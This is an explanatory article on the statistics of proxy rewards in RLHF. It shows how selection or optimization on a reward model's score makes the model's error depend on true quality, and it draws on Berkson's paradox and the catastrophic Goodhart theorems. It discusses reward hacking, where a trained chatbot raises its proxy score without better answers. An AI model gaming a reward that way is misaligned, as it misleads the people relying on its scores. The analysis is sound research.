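# How optimization makes proxy error depend on true value

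## What it means to call proxy error independent of true value

A proxy score is a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. Companies that train chatbots rely on one because they can't directly measure how good an answer is. They collect human judgements of sample answers, fit a second neural network (a reward model) to those judgements, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reward models are always somewhat wrong, because data are limited and annotators have biases, so training can raise the score without improving the answers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it.

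Much of the theory starts from one line of algebra. Let V be the true value of an output, meaning how good it really is by the standard one cares about. Let U be its proxy score, and let X be the error, the proxy score minus the true value. Then

U = V + X.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle. One answer is short and correct. Its true value is 6 and the reward model gives it 5, so the error is −1. Another answer is long, confident and wrong, with a true value of 2 and a score of 7, so the error is +5. The equation is true by definition, since X is whatever remains after subtracting V from U. Assumptions about X are empirical claims, and a common one in theorems about optimizing U is that X and V are independent.

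### Independence needs a distribution

Once the prompt, the reward model and the standard of quality are fixed, every possible answer has exactly one V and exactly one X. Neither is random. The randomness lies in which answer the chatbot happens to write, and so a statement about independence concerns two functions together with a distribution over outputs. The base distribution is the distribution before optimization, for example the answers of a model that has not yet gone through reward training. X and V are independent under it if, for all numbers x and v,

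P(X ≤ x and V ≤ v) = P(X ≤ x) · P(V ≤ v).

The equation means that, for an answer drawn from the base model, learning its true value gives you no information about its error. The equation may fail for answers drawn from another distribution, even though each answer's true value and error stay the same. The claim "the reward model's error is independent of quality" is therefore incomplete without a distribution, just as "the average height is 170 cm" is incomplete without a population.

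Independence is also hard to check. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had the chatbot Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores give a histogram of U for one distribution of texts. But many different pairs of V and X add up to the same histogram, so testing whether V and X are independent would require a separate measurement of V on the same texts.

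### Independence, zero correlation and unbiased error

People often mistake two weaker conditions for independence. Zero correlation means that the error X and the true value V have no linear relation on average: E[XV] = E[X]·E[V], where E is the average over the distribution. Unbiased error means that the error averages zero at every level of true value: E[X | V = v] = 0 for all v. Independence requires much more, because the whole distribution of X, including its spread and extremes, must be the same at every v.

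Zero correlation is the weakest of these conditions. Let V take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the error be V² − 2/3. The correlation is zero, even though V determines the error completely. The proxy is 1/3 too high for the best and worst answers and 2/3 too low for the middling ones.

Unbiased error rules out that example, because the average error there varies with V, but it still leaves room for dependence. Kwa and colleagues give a case in a footnote. True value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For answers with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. For all other answers the error is exactly 0. The proxy is unbiased everywhere, and it is perfectly accurate on the best answers, which sounds like an improvement on independent noise. The effect on selection is the reverse. An answer outside the middle band can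 reach an extreme score only by being extremely good, and that is much rarer than a mediocre answer with an enormous lucky error. So the top scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers. With independent errors of the same size, ever stricter selection on the score would raise expected true value without limit, and here it does not. (The footnote gives the limiting value as 0. It works out at 1, because an answer near the top of the band needs a slightly smaller error to clear the threshold, and at extreme thresholds that small advantage decides the matter. Either way the limit is finite.)

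If a reward model's developer reports that errors "average out" at each quality level, this does not show that the errors are independent of true value, as a theorem about independent error requires.

### Berkson's paradox

Independence can also hold in a population but fail in a selected part of it. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) is the standard reference. Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worried about his colleagues' habit of studying how diseases occur together by looking at hospital patients. Some doctors at the time were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes.

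Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes Berkson's work as a retrospective study of in-patients. According to Downey in *Jumping to Conclusions*, however, Berkson used a simulated population in which 1% of people have diabetes, 3% have cholecystitis (an inflamed gall bladder), and the two diseases are unrelated by construction. In Downey's simplified version with a million people, someone with one of the diseases has a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital sample, someone with both has a 9.75% chance, and someone with neither has a 1% chance.

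| | People in the population | Expected in the hospital sample |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and cholecystitis | 300 | 29 |
| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 485 |
| Cholecystitis only | 29,700 | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of diabetics have cholecystitis, and so do 3% of everyone else. Among hospital patients, the figures are 5.7% for diabetics and 13.4% for the others. A patient without diabetes is in hospital for some other reason, and cholecystitis is a likely one. Diabetes and cholecystitis are therefore negatively related among the hospital's patients because of how patients come to be admitted, without any biological link between the diseases.

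Epidemiologists now call a variable that two others influence a collider. Admission is a collider here because both diseases lead to it, and selecting on a collider can make its causes dependent. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) traced this problem through early research on the pandemic in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. In one case, users of a British symptom-tracking app who took ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, were about twice as likely to report COVID-19 symptoms, even after adjustment for age, weight and other illnesses. In an earlier, smaller release of the same data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had taken a test, the association disappeared or turned slightly protective. These analyses had different rules for entering the sample, and the app's researchers found that non-random participation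 was enough to explain their result.

Griffith and colleagues also examined who got tested. Of the 486,967 participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, 1,410 had COVID-19 test data at the time, and 811 of the 2,556 characteristics examined were associated with having been tested. Because the infection rate among untested participants was unknown, this result shows how many opportunities there were for spurious associations, but not how large any such association was.

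Older work measured associations both with and without selection. In *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet supported the importance of the bias with data, and they used household surveys to do so. Catalog of Bias reports a similar comparison by David Sackett from 1979. In a random sample of the general population, respiratory and locomotor disease were unrelated, with relative odds of 1.06. Among members of the sample who had recently been in hospital, the relative odds were 4.06.

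That association is positive, whereas the one in the diabetes example is negative. Whether selection on a collider creates dependence, and with what sign, depends on how the two causes combine. According to Griffith and colleagues, selection leaves two independent causes unassociated if their effects on the chance of selection multiply exactly. It makes them positively associated if the joint effect is greater than that, and negatively associated if it is smaller. In Downey's hospital, each disease alone multiplies the chance of admission by five, from 1% to 5%, so exact multiplication would give people with both diseases a 25% chance. The hospital would then hold 75 such patients, and 13.4% of its diabetics would have cholecystitis, the same share as among its other patients.

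A proxy score resembles a collider in that V and X both feed into it, although they are added together rather than causing an event. The closest everyday parallel is selecting people by a total score. Downey examined the mathematics and verbal scores of about 1,400 young Americans who had taken the SAT, a college admission test. The correlation between the two scores was 0.73 over the whole group, but −0.33 among the 95 who met an imaginary university's required total of 1,320. With a required total of 1,200, it was close to zero, which shows that a selected sample can look uncorrelated because selection has cancelled a dependence that exists in the population.

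(The "Berkson error model", which appears for instance in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, is a different idea from the same statistician, a way of describing an unobserved true exposure by means of an available estimate of it.)

### The smallest example

The effect can occur even when the proxy score depends on just two coin flips. Let the true value V and the proxy error X be independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that a base model produces all four combinations equally often. We then keep only the outputs with a proxy score of at least 1.

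| V | X | U | Probability before selection | Probability after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The correlation between V and X is 0 before selection. After selection, V and X each average 2/3 and their product averages 1/3, so their covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. Each has variance 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so their correlation is (−1/9) / (2/9) = −1/2.

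Among the kept outputs, one with no error must have V = 1, or it would have scored 0. One with an error of 1 has V = 1 only half the time. The error gave no information about true value before selection, but now it does, even though selection didn't change V or X in any row of the table. Dependence that is absent under the base distribution but present after optimization is called induced dependence.

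Average true value rose from 1/2 to 2/3 despite the negative correlation between X and V. The correlation does not imply a loss of quality, because it does not determine the average level of V.

### Ways of optimizing a proxy score

The coin example uses threshold selection, which keeps only the base outputs whose proxy score is at least t. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it could model an agent that picks at random among the actions it finds acceptable. Threshold selection is the easiest method to analyse, and developers use it when they generate many answers and keep only those that score above a cutoff.

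Best-of-n selection is softer. It draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Any output the base model can produce may still be kept, but a low-scoring one is kept only if no other draw scores higher. With two draws from the coin model, the output with V = X = 0 is kept 1/16 of the time, down from 1/4 with a single draw.

Both methods change how often each base output occurs. The reweighting function, w, is an output's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. (A "policy" is a system considered as a distribution over what it does.) In the coin example, w is 4/3 for the three kinds of output that remain and 0 for the other.

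To say how far a policy has moved overall, researchers use KL divergence, the average of log w over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coin example comes to log(4/3), or about 0.29 nats. RLHF developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, hoping to keep the chatbot near the region where the reward model is accurate. They then try to maximize

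E[U] − β · KL(policy, base),

where the number β sets the price of moving away. The policy that does this best is the KL-regularized optimum. It gives each base output a weight proportional to exp(U/β), so that a small β favours high scores steeply and a large β leaves the base model almost as it was.

In practice, developers use reinforcement learning. Over many rounds, the system produces outputs and receives scores, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the KL penalty is in place, the goal of this training is the KL-regularized optimum, but a given run is not guaranteed to reach it. Developers also often change β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. A formula that is exact for the optimum is therefore an approximation, possibly a bad one, for a trained chatbot.

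### Heavy and light tails

Theorems about proxy error usually divide the cases by how likely extreme errors are. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, as are distributions whose tails fall like a power of x.

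Light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions differ in how likely an already extreme value is to be even more extreme. If a normal variable is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least 5 above is under 1%. For a variable whose tail falls as 1/x³, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5, and a value above 40 has the same chance of being above 50. Huge values are rare in both cases, but in a heavy-tailed distribution, a value that is already huge has a good chance of being substantially larger. As a result, when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. A heavy-tailed score also has no KL-regularized optimum for any β, because the weights exp(U/β) add up to infinity.

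A chatbot with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, and no distribution over a finite set is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. The Starling scores of Llama's texts looked light-tailed by that test, and close to normal. This is evidence about U, and Kwa and colleagues take it as a strong sign, though not proof, that the error is light-tailed too.

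### Where the 2024 theorems assume independence

The first three of the six numbered theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* do not assume that true value V and error X are independent, because each concerns a single quantity rather than the joint behaviour of V and X. Theorem 1 covers how far the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution can rise for a small KL divergence, Theorem 2 does the same for a light-tailed distribution, and Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed case to the total reward of a policy such as a language model. The result behind the paper's title is a corollary of these three theorems, so it does not need independence either. According to this corollary, if true value is light-tailed and errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed, a KL penalty does not rule out catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy score grows without limit while expected true value ends no higher than under the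 base distribution.

Theorems 4 to 6 describe what happens to V when someone optimizes the sum V + X, so the joint behaviour of V and X matters. Theorem 4 concerns the KL-regularized optimum as β goes to zero, when V and X are both light-tailed. Theorems 5 and 6 concern threshold selection as t goes to infinity. Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error and shows that threshold selection, like KL regularization, can produce catastrophic Goodhart. Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. The formal statements of Theorems 5 and 6 include independence, but that of Theorem 4 omits it, which could mislead someone who reads only the theorem. Kwa and colleagues do include the condition when they introduce Theorem 4 and again when they discuss their assumptions, where they add that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

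All three theorems assume that X and V are independent under the base distribution. Theorem 5, for instance, starts with two independent variables and then conditions on V + X being at least t. It does not require V and X to be independent among the outputs that pass this threshold, and the coin example shows that they need not be. A correlation between error and true value in a trained chatbot's answers therefore does not by itself contradict the assumption. Nor does independence in the base model directly show how the two are related in the answers that users receive.

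## How to calculate the dependence that selection creates

Keeping only the coin outputs with a score of at least 1 changed the correlation between V and X from 0 to −1/2. The same kind of calculation works for any base distribution if the optimizer chooses between outputs by their scores alone. The result depends on the shape of the reweighting function w, particularly on whether its logarithm is straight or curved.

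### The joint distribution after optimization

Suppose that w depends on an output only through its score, so that the optimizer multiplies the probability of every output scoring u by the same number, w(u). Threshold selection, best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum all work like this. (Reinforcement learning can also favour one output over another with the same score, and then the formulas below don't apply as they stand.)

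Now take all the outputs to one prompt that have true value v and error x. They all score v + x, so the optimizer multiplies the probability of the whole group by w(v + x). If V and X are independent under the base distribution, the group's base probability is p_V(v) · p_X(x), where p_V and p_X are the separate distributions of true value and error. After optimization it is

p(v, x) = p_V(v) · p_X(x) · w(v + x).

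For continuous variables, the same equation holds with densities in place of probabilities. The new probabilities still add up to 1 because w by definition averages 1 over the base distribution. Each of the first two factors involves only one of the variables, so only the third can make V and X dependent.

The formula also describes a hospital sample. If w has a maximum, one way to optimize is to draw outputs from the base model and admit each one with probability w(u) divided by that maximum. The probability of admission then depends on the sum of V and X. Epidemiologists state results about collider bias in terms of the chance of entering a study, and these results also apply to proxy scores if that chance is treated as a multiple of w.

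### Only an exponential weight preserves independence

V and X remain independent if and only if w(v + x) factors into a function of v times a function of x. If it does, the first factor can be absorbed into p_V and the second into p_X. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (Geenens, 2023) proves more generally that, under mild technical conditions, two joint distributions have the same dependence structure if and only if their ratio is a positive function of one variable times a positive function of the other.

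Very few functions of a sum split in this way. Taking logarithms, the requirement is

log w(v + x) = A(v) + B(x)

for some functions A and B. Suppose that V and X can each take any real value and that log w is smooth. Differentiate both sides with respect to v and then with respect to x. The right side becomes 0 and the left side becomes the second derivative of log w at the score v + x. That second derivative is therefore 0 at every score, log w is a straight line, and

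w(u) = C · exp(ku)

for constants C and k. With k = 1/β, this is the weight of the KL-regularized optimum.

The two coins illustrate the criterion. If each extra point of score triples the weight, the four combinations of V and X have weights 1, 3, 3 and 9, and probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16. V = 1 in 3 out of 4 outputs with no error, and in the same share, 9 out of 12, of outputs with an error of 1. V and X therefore remain independent, even though the optimizer has shifted probability heavily towards high scores. These are the weights of a KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91.

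Other weights on the same coins give different results. The odds ratio in the table below is P(0,0) · P(1,1) divided by P(0,1) · P(1,0), and it equals 1 when V and X are independent.

| Relative weight of scores 0, 1 and 2 | Method | Odds ratio | Correlation of V and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | Threshold at 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1, 4, 7 | Best of two | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| 1, 3, 9 | KL-regularized optimum, β ≈ 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
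| 1, 2, 8 | No standard method | 2 | +0.13 |

Epidemiologists have long known the rule behind the third column. In *The Directions of Selection Bias*, Jiang and Ding (2016) state that, for two binary variables, the odds ratio among selected people equals the odds ratio in the population times the interaction of the two variables in selection. The interaction is the same cross-ratio, computed from the four groups' chances of being selected. With the admission chances in Downey's hospital, it is (1% × 9.75%) / (5% × 5%) = 0.39, and the odds ratio calculated from the patient counts is also 0.39. According to Jiang and Ding, the interaction was greater than 1 in Berkson's original examples, so they produced a positive association.

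Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the size of the effect as well as its sign. For the coins, their formula reduces to

Cov(V, X) = (1/16) · [w(0) · w(2) − w(1)²].

For the threshold, w(0) = 0 and w(1) = w(2) = 4/3, which gives the covariance of −1/9 found earlier. With weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9, the bracket is 0.

The coins can produce only three scores, so they test the exponential criterion only at those three points. In some discrete cases, weights that are not exponential also preserve independence. If V is 0 or 1 and X is 0 or 10, the score determines both, and weights of 1, 2, 5 and 10 for the scores 0, 1, 10 and 11 preserve independence although no exponential curve passes through them. When V and X range over the whole real line, many pairs share each score, and only exponential weights preserve independence.

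### The curvature of log w gives the sign

When log w bends, the direction of the bend determines the sign of the dependence. To see why, choose two true values, v < v′, and two errors, x < x′, and compare the four kinds of output that they make. The base odds ratio is 1, so after optimization it is

[w(v + x) · w(v′ + x′)] / [w(v + x′) · w(v′ + x)].

The lowest and highest of the four scores are in the numerator and the two middle scores are in the denominator, and both pairs have the same total. For a concave function, one that bends downwards, the sum over the middle pair is at least as large as the sum over the outer pair. So if log w is concave, the odds ratio is at most 1, and V and X are negatively dependent. If log w is convex, the odds ratio is at least 1, and they are positively dependent. If log w is linear, every such ratio is exactly 1. None of this requires w to be smooth, so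 it also covers a threshold, where w jumps suddenly.

This is a strong form of dependence, because the inequality holds for every choice of two values and two errors. *Minimum information dependence modeling* (2022) calls the positive version with strict inequality "total dependence". The negative version implies that the whole distribution of errors among optimized outputs shifts downwards as true value rises, so the average error falls and the correlation of V and X can't be positive.

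Statisticians have a continuous measure that fits the problem closely. In 1987, Holland and Wang proposed describing dependence at a point by the mixed second derivative of the log density, ∂² log p(v, x) / ∂v ∂x. Sukeda and Sei (2024), in *Relative local dependence of bivariate copulas*, explain it as the continuous version of the log odds ratio, which is what one gets by moving the two values and the two errors in the argument above ever closer together. Apply it to the reweighting formula. The terms log p_V(v) and log p_X(x) each involve one variable and vanish, which leaves

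local dependence of V and X = (log w)″(v + x).

The local dependence at any output is thus the curvature of log w at that output's score. If V and X are already dependent in the base distribution, the optimizer adds this curvature to their existing local dependence. A concave log w can therefore cancel a positive dependence in the base model, much as the lower SAT cutoff did in Downey's data.

This measure is good for finding the sign of a dependence but poor for comparing reward models. Sukeda and Sei point out that its size changes when the variables are rescaled. If a developer reports scores, values and errors out of 100 instead of out of 10, every local dependence shrinks by a factor of 100, while its sign and the correlation stay the same. *Dependence function for bivariate cdf's* (2014) lists another limitation, which is that the measure has no normalized range comparable to a correlation's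 −1 to 1.

A similar result holds for variables with more than two values. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) models the log of the probability of selection as a constant, plus a term in each of two variables, plus δ times their product. The paper shows that selection leaves the regression coefficient between the variables unchanged when δ = 0 and otherwise shifts it in proportion to δ, for binary, continuous and count outcomes. Here, the curvature of log w corresponds to δ, because near any given score a curved log w contains a term in v · x whose coefficient is that curvature.

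The logarithmic scale matters even when selection doesn't follow a log-additive model. Gkatzionis and colleagues simulated ten million individuals under each of nine combinations of outcome and selection rule, with one of the two variables binary. When they fitted the log-additive model, which was wrong for these data, its interaction was linearly related to the size of the bias, but the interaction in the true logistic or probit model was not.

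### What common methods do

The weight w is usually easy to work out for a given method, and the shape of log w then determines the sign of the dependence. In the table, F(u) is the share of base outputs that score at most u, and each weight omits a constant factor. The last column assumes that V and X are independent under the base distribution.

| Method | Weight w(u) | Shape of log w | Induced dependence |
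|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold selection | 1 if u ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Concave | Negative |
| Keeping outputs with a logistic probability | 1 / (1 + exp(−k(u − t))) | Concave | Negative |
| Best-of-n, Gaussian scores | F(u)^(n−1) | Concave | Negative |
| χ²-regularized optimum | u − c if u > c, otherwise 0 | Concave | Negative |
| KL-regularized optimum, where it exists | exp(u/β) | Straight | None |
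| The same with scores capped at c | exp(min(u, c)/β) | Concave | Negative |
| The same with a floor of c under the scores | exp(max(u, c)/β) | Convex | Positive |
| Base model mixed with its own top scorers | 1 if u < t, otherwise a constant above 1 | Neither | Either sign |

Under threshold selection, log w is constant for scores above t, so its curvature there is 0 and V and X have no local dependence among the kept outputs. They are dependent only because selection removes some pairs of values, such as a low V with a low X. Geenens uses the existing term quasi-independence for variables whose dependence comes entirely from the shape of the region they can occupy. If t = 3, for example, every output with V of at least 1 and X of at least 2 passes, so V and X are still independent within that group. The dependence appears only in groups where the threshold removes some of the outputs.

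For best-of-n, assuming no ties, an output with score u is selected if the other n − 1 draws score lower, which happens with probability F(u)^(n−1). The dependence is therefore negative whenever log F is concave, as it is for a Gaussian distribution. Log F can fail to be concave, for example when a base model produces one cluster of poor answers and another of good ones. F is then nearly flat between the clusters, and log F is convex where F starts to rise again. At those scores, V and X become positively dependent locally.

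In one contrived case, best-of-n creates no dependence at all. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let V = −Z₁²/2 and X = −Z₂²/2. Then F(u) = exp(u) for all scores u ≤ 0, and the weight is proportional to exp((n − 1)u), so best-of-n is identical to a KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/(n − 1).

The χ² row comes from an alternative to the KL penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalizing χ² divergence, which for a single output is the base average of (w − 1)². (In environments with many steps, they apply it to the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits.) The optimum takes one line to find. At each score, the designer wants the w that maximizes w · u − β(w − 1)², minus a multiplier λ times w that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to 0 gives

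w(u) = 1 + (u − λ)/(2β),

or 0 where that expression is negative. The weight rises in a straight line and not exponentially, and the logarithm of a straight line is concave. The local dependence is −1/(u − c)², where c is the score at which the weight reaches 0, so it fades among the highest scores. This agrees with a result of Jiang and Ding for two binary causes: when each cause simply adds to the chance of selection and both raise it, the odds ratio among the selected falls. They prove the same for a logistic chance of selection without interaction, which corresponds to the second row of the table.

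The "none" in the table's row for KL penalties is not a recommendation to use them, because a KL-regularized optimum may not exist. A heavy-tailed score has no such optimum, and a score whose tail falls like exp(−au) has one only if β is greater than 1/a. The χ² optimum requires only that the score have finite variance.

Capping and flooring matter because developers often transform scores before optimizing them. Kwa and colleagues mention work on Atari games that clips changes in score to the range from −1 to 1, and they suggest bounded rewards to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. As a function of the original score U, log w bends downwards at a cap and upwards at a floor. Clipping on both sides therefore creates dependence of both signs, at different scores, even under a KL penalty that would otherwise create none. If the error is instead measured relative to the clipped score, it becomes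 the clipped score minus V, which is generally not independent of V even before selection.

Kwa and colleagues use the construction in the last row to prove their theorem about heavy tails. Its policy behaves almost like the base model but produces outputs above some very high score more often. A jump from one positive weight to another is neither concave nor convex, so the sign rule does not apply and the dependence has to be calculated directly.

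### The Gaussian case

Let V and X be independent standard normal variables. Their sum U has variance 2. Their difference D = V − X also has variance 2, and for normal variables of equal variance the sum and the difference are independent. Reweighting by U therefore changes the distribution of U and leaves D alone. Since V = (U + D)/2 and X = (U − D)/2, everything depends on one number, the variance s² of the scores after optimization:

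Corr(X, V) = (s² − 2) / (s² + 2), and Corr(U, V) = s / √(s² + 2).

Error and true value become negatively correlated if optimized scores are less spread out than base scores, and positively correlated if they are more spread out.

Suppose selection keeps only outputs whose U is more than two standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of U is √2, so the threshold is 2.83, and about 2.3% of base outputs pass it. A normal variable restricted to values above this cutoff keeps 11.4% of its original variance, so s² falls from 2 to 0.229. The correlation of X with V falls from 0 to −1.771/2.229, or about −0.79, and the correlation of U with V falls from 0.71 to 0.32.

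The table gives other cases. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats for best-of-n and −log p nats for a threshold, where p is the share that passes. For the KL-regularized optimum, it is 1/β² nats here, with β chosen to match the threshold just described.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Corr(X, V) | Corr(U, V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
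| Best of 10 | 1.40 | −0.49 | 0.51 |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | −0.69 | 0.39 |
| Threshold at the mean | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.52 |
| Threshold 1 standard deviation up | 1.84 | −0.67 | 0.41 |
| Threshold 2 standard deviations up | 3.78 | −0.79 | 0.32 |
| Threshold 3 standard deviations up | 6.61 | −0.87 | 0.26 |
| χ² optimum with no weight below the mean score | 0.98 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β ≈ 0.51 | 3.78 | 0 | 0.71 |

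The distance a policy has moved from the base model doesn't determine the dependence between error and true value. The threshold at two standard deviations and the KL-regularized optimum are equally far from the base model, but the correlation is −0.79 under the threshold and zero at the optimum. Exponential weighting raises the means of V and X by 1/β each and leaves their variances unchanged, so the joint distribution shifts without changing shape. A threshold keeps only the outputs above the line X = t − V. As t rises, the kept outputs concentrate near that line, and the correlation approaches −1.

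A more accurate proxy reduces the effect only slightly. If the error X has half the standard deviation of the true value V, selecting cases where the proxy U is more than two standard deviations above its mean still changes the correlation of X with V from 0 to −0.72 and lowers the correlation of U with V from 0.89 to 0.56.

Selection can also make the correlation between X and V positive. One example is a policy that behaves like the base model nine times out of ten and otherwise draws from the top-scoring 2.3% of base outputs. The high-scoring group raises the variance of U from 2 to 2.84, and the correlation is +0.17. It is positive because most of the policy's outputs are ordinary and a minority are high on both V and X.

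### Pooling prompts

V and X are positively correlated in that mixture even though they are uncorrelated in one of its parts and strongly negatively correlated in the other. This is possible because, when groups are pooled, the overall covariance of V and X is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of the groups' averages. The same rule explains why, in the Gaussian example, X and V have a correlation of −0.79 among the kept outputs and −0.06 among the rejected ones, but 0 over all outputs. The kept outputs have higher averages of both V and X, and this difference between the groups offsets the negative covariance within them.

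Prompts also divide answers into groups, and pooling those groups can make V and X correlated after optimization. Suppose that a chatbot answers two prompts equally often. On a narrow factual question, the base answers vary little, and V and X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. On an open-ended request, they are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 4. Before optimization, V and X have zero correlation across both prompts. Exponential weighting raises the mean of a normal variable by its variance divided by β, so at the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1, the means of V and X both rise to 1 on the first prompt and to 4 on the second. V and X are still independent on each prompt, but their correlation in the pooled answers is 2.25/4.75, or about 0.47.

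The exponential criterion applies to one prompt at a time, so it hasn't failed here. A chatbot can't choose its prompts, so the optimum normalizes the probabilities separately for each one, and the pooled answers don't follow a single function w(u). Differences between prompts can also produce a negative correlation. If the reward model scores answers too high on hard prompts, where true value is low, and too low on easy ones, the pooled correlation is negative before any optimization. A correlation computed over a mixed batch of prompts therefore doesn't show how selection changed the answers to any one prompt.

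### What reweighting by score leaves unchanged

Selection on the score changes how V relates to X, but it doesn't change how V relates to U. Consider all the outputs to a prompt that score exactly u. The optimizer multiplies their probabilities by the same number, w(u), so their proportions relative to one another stay the same. If 30% of the base outputs scoring 4 were good answers, then 30% of the optimized outputs scoring 4 are good answers. In symbols,

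p(v | u) after optimization = p(v | u) before optimization,

at every score that the optimized policy still produces. This needs no assumption that V and X are independent under the base distribution, or about their tails. It needs only that w depends on nothing but the score.

Kwa and colleagues use this property to prove their Theorem 3. They build a policy by multiplying the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between two policies is always the sum of two parts: the divergence between their reward distributions, and the average divergence between their distributions of outputs at a given reward. In this construction the second part is zero, so all of the divergence comes from the change in the reward distribution.

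In the Gaussian case, outputs with score u have an average true value of u/2 and a standard deviation of 0.71 around that average, both before and after selection. The correlation of U with V still falls from 0.71 to 0.32 under the two-standard-deviation threshold, because selection narrows the range of scores. The same spread around the average then makes up a larger share of the variation in V.

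In the Gaussian case, plain selection on the score cuts the correlation between proxy and true value by more than half, even though the proxy is exactly as informative about any given output as it was before. A weaker correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that optimization has made the proxy worse. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy. They report that this correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy in four realistic settings (traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and RLHF). Their definition of reward hacking also requires the true reward to fall below the base policy's, and in these settings it did.

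The relation between V and U is also easier to study than the relation between V and X, because a developer can estimate it from base outputs before optimizing anything. But high-scoring base outputs are rare. If V and X are standard normal, only about 1 base output in 430 scores above 4, whereas nearly all the outputs of a strongly optimized policy may score that high.

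## What the induced dependence does to true value

If error and true value are independent under the base distribution, selecting for a high proxy score can't lower average true value below its base level, no matter how strong a negative correlation the selection creates between the two. The gain in average true value can be unlimited, modest or zero, depending mainly on the tail of the error.

### Average true value cannot fall below its base level

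The proof requires that X and V be independent across the base outputs to a given prompt, and that the reweighting function w depend only on the score and never decrease as the score rises. Average true value after optimization is then E[V · w(V + X)], where E is the average over base outputs.

Hold the error fixed at some number x and independently draw two base outputs with that error. Call their true values V and V′. The better output also has the higher score, so its weight is at least as large, and

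(V − V′) · (w(V + x) − w(V′ + x)) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and averaging over all such pairs gives

E[V · w(V + x)] ≥ E[V] · E[w(V + x)].

Independence matters at this step. V has the same distribution at every level of error, so E[V] is the same number whatever x is. Now average both sides over the errors. The right side becomes E[V] times the average weight, which is 1, and so

E[V · w(V + X)] ≥ E[V].

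In the coin example, the negative correlation arose because the threshold raised average true value from 1/2 to 1 among outputs with no error and left it at 1/2 among the others. In general, outputs with large errors may have lower average true value than outputs with small errors, but the average does not fall below the base average at any level of error.

The same proof works if V is replaced by any quantity that rises with V, so the share of outputs that meet a given standard of quality can't fall either. All the methods in the earlier table of weights satisfy the condition on w, including the mixture that creates positive dependence. If there are many prompts, the inequality holds for each one, and so for the average over prompts.

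Under these assumptions, the worst optimization can do is leave true value at its base level. "Catastrophic" in catastrophic Goodhart therefore means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it makes the outputs worse. If true value ends below its base level, one of the assumptions must be false. If it rises and then declines but stays above the base level, independence may still hold.

### Gains at equal KL divergence

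In the Gaussian example, where V and X are independent and standard normal, keeping only outputs that score at least two standard deviations above the mean raises the average score from 0 to 3.36. Average true value is half the average score, so it rises from 0 to 1.68. This selection moves the output distribution 3.78 nats from the base model. A KL-regularized optimum at the same distance has β ≈ 0.51 and an average true value of 1/β, or about 1.95.

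| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Average V | Corr(X, V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2 standard deviations up | 3.78 | 1.68 | −0.79 |
| Best of 118 | 3.78 | 1.81 | −0.70 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β ≈ 0.51 | 3.78 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Base model, with top 2.3% one time in ten | 0.11 | 0.17 | +0.17 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β ≈ 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 |

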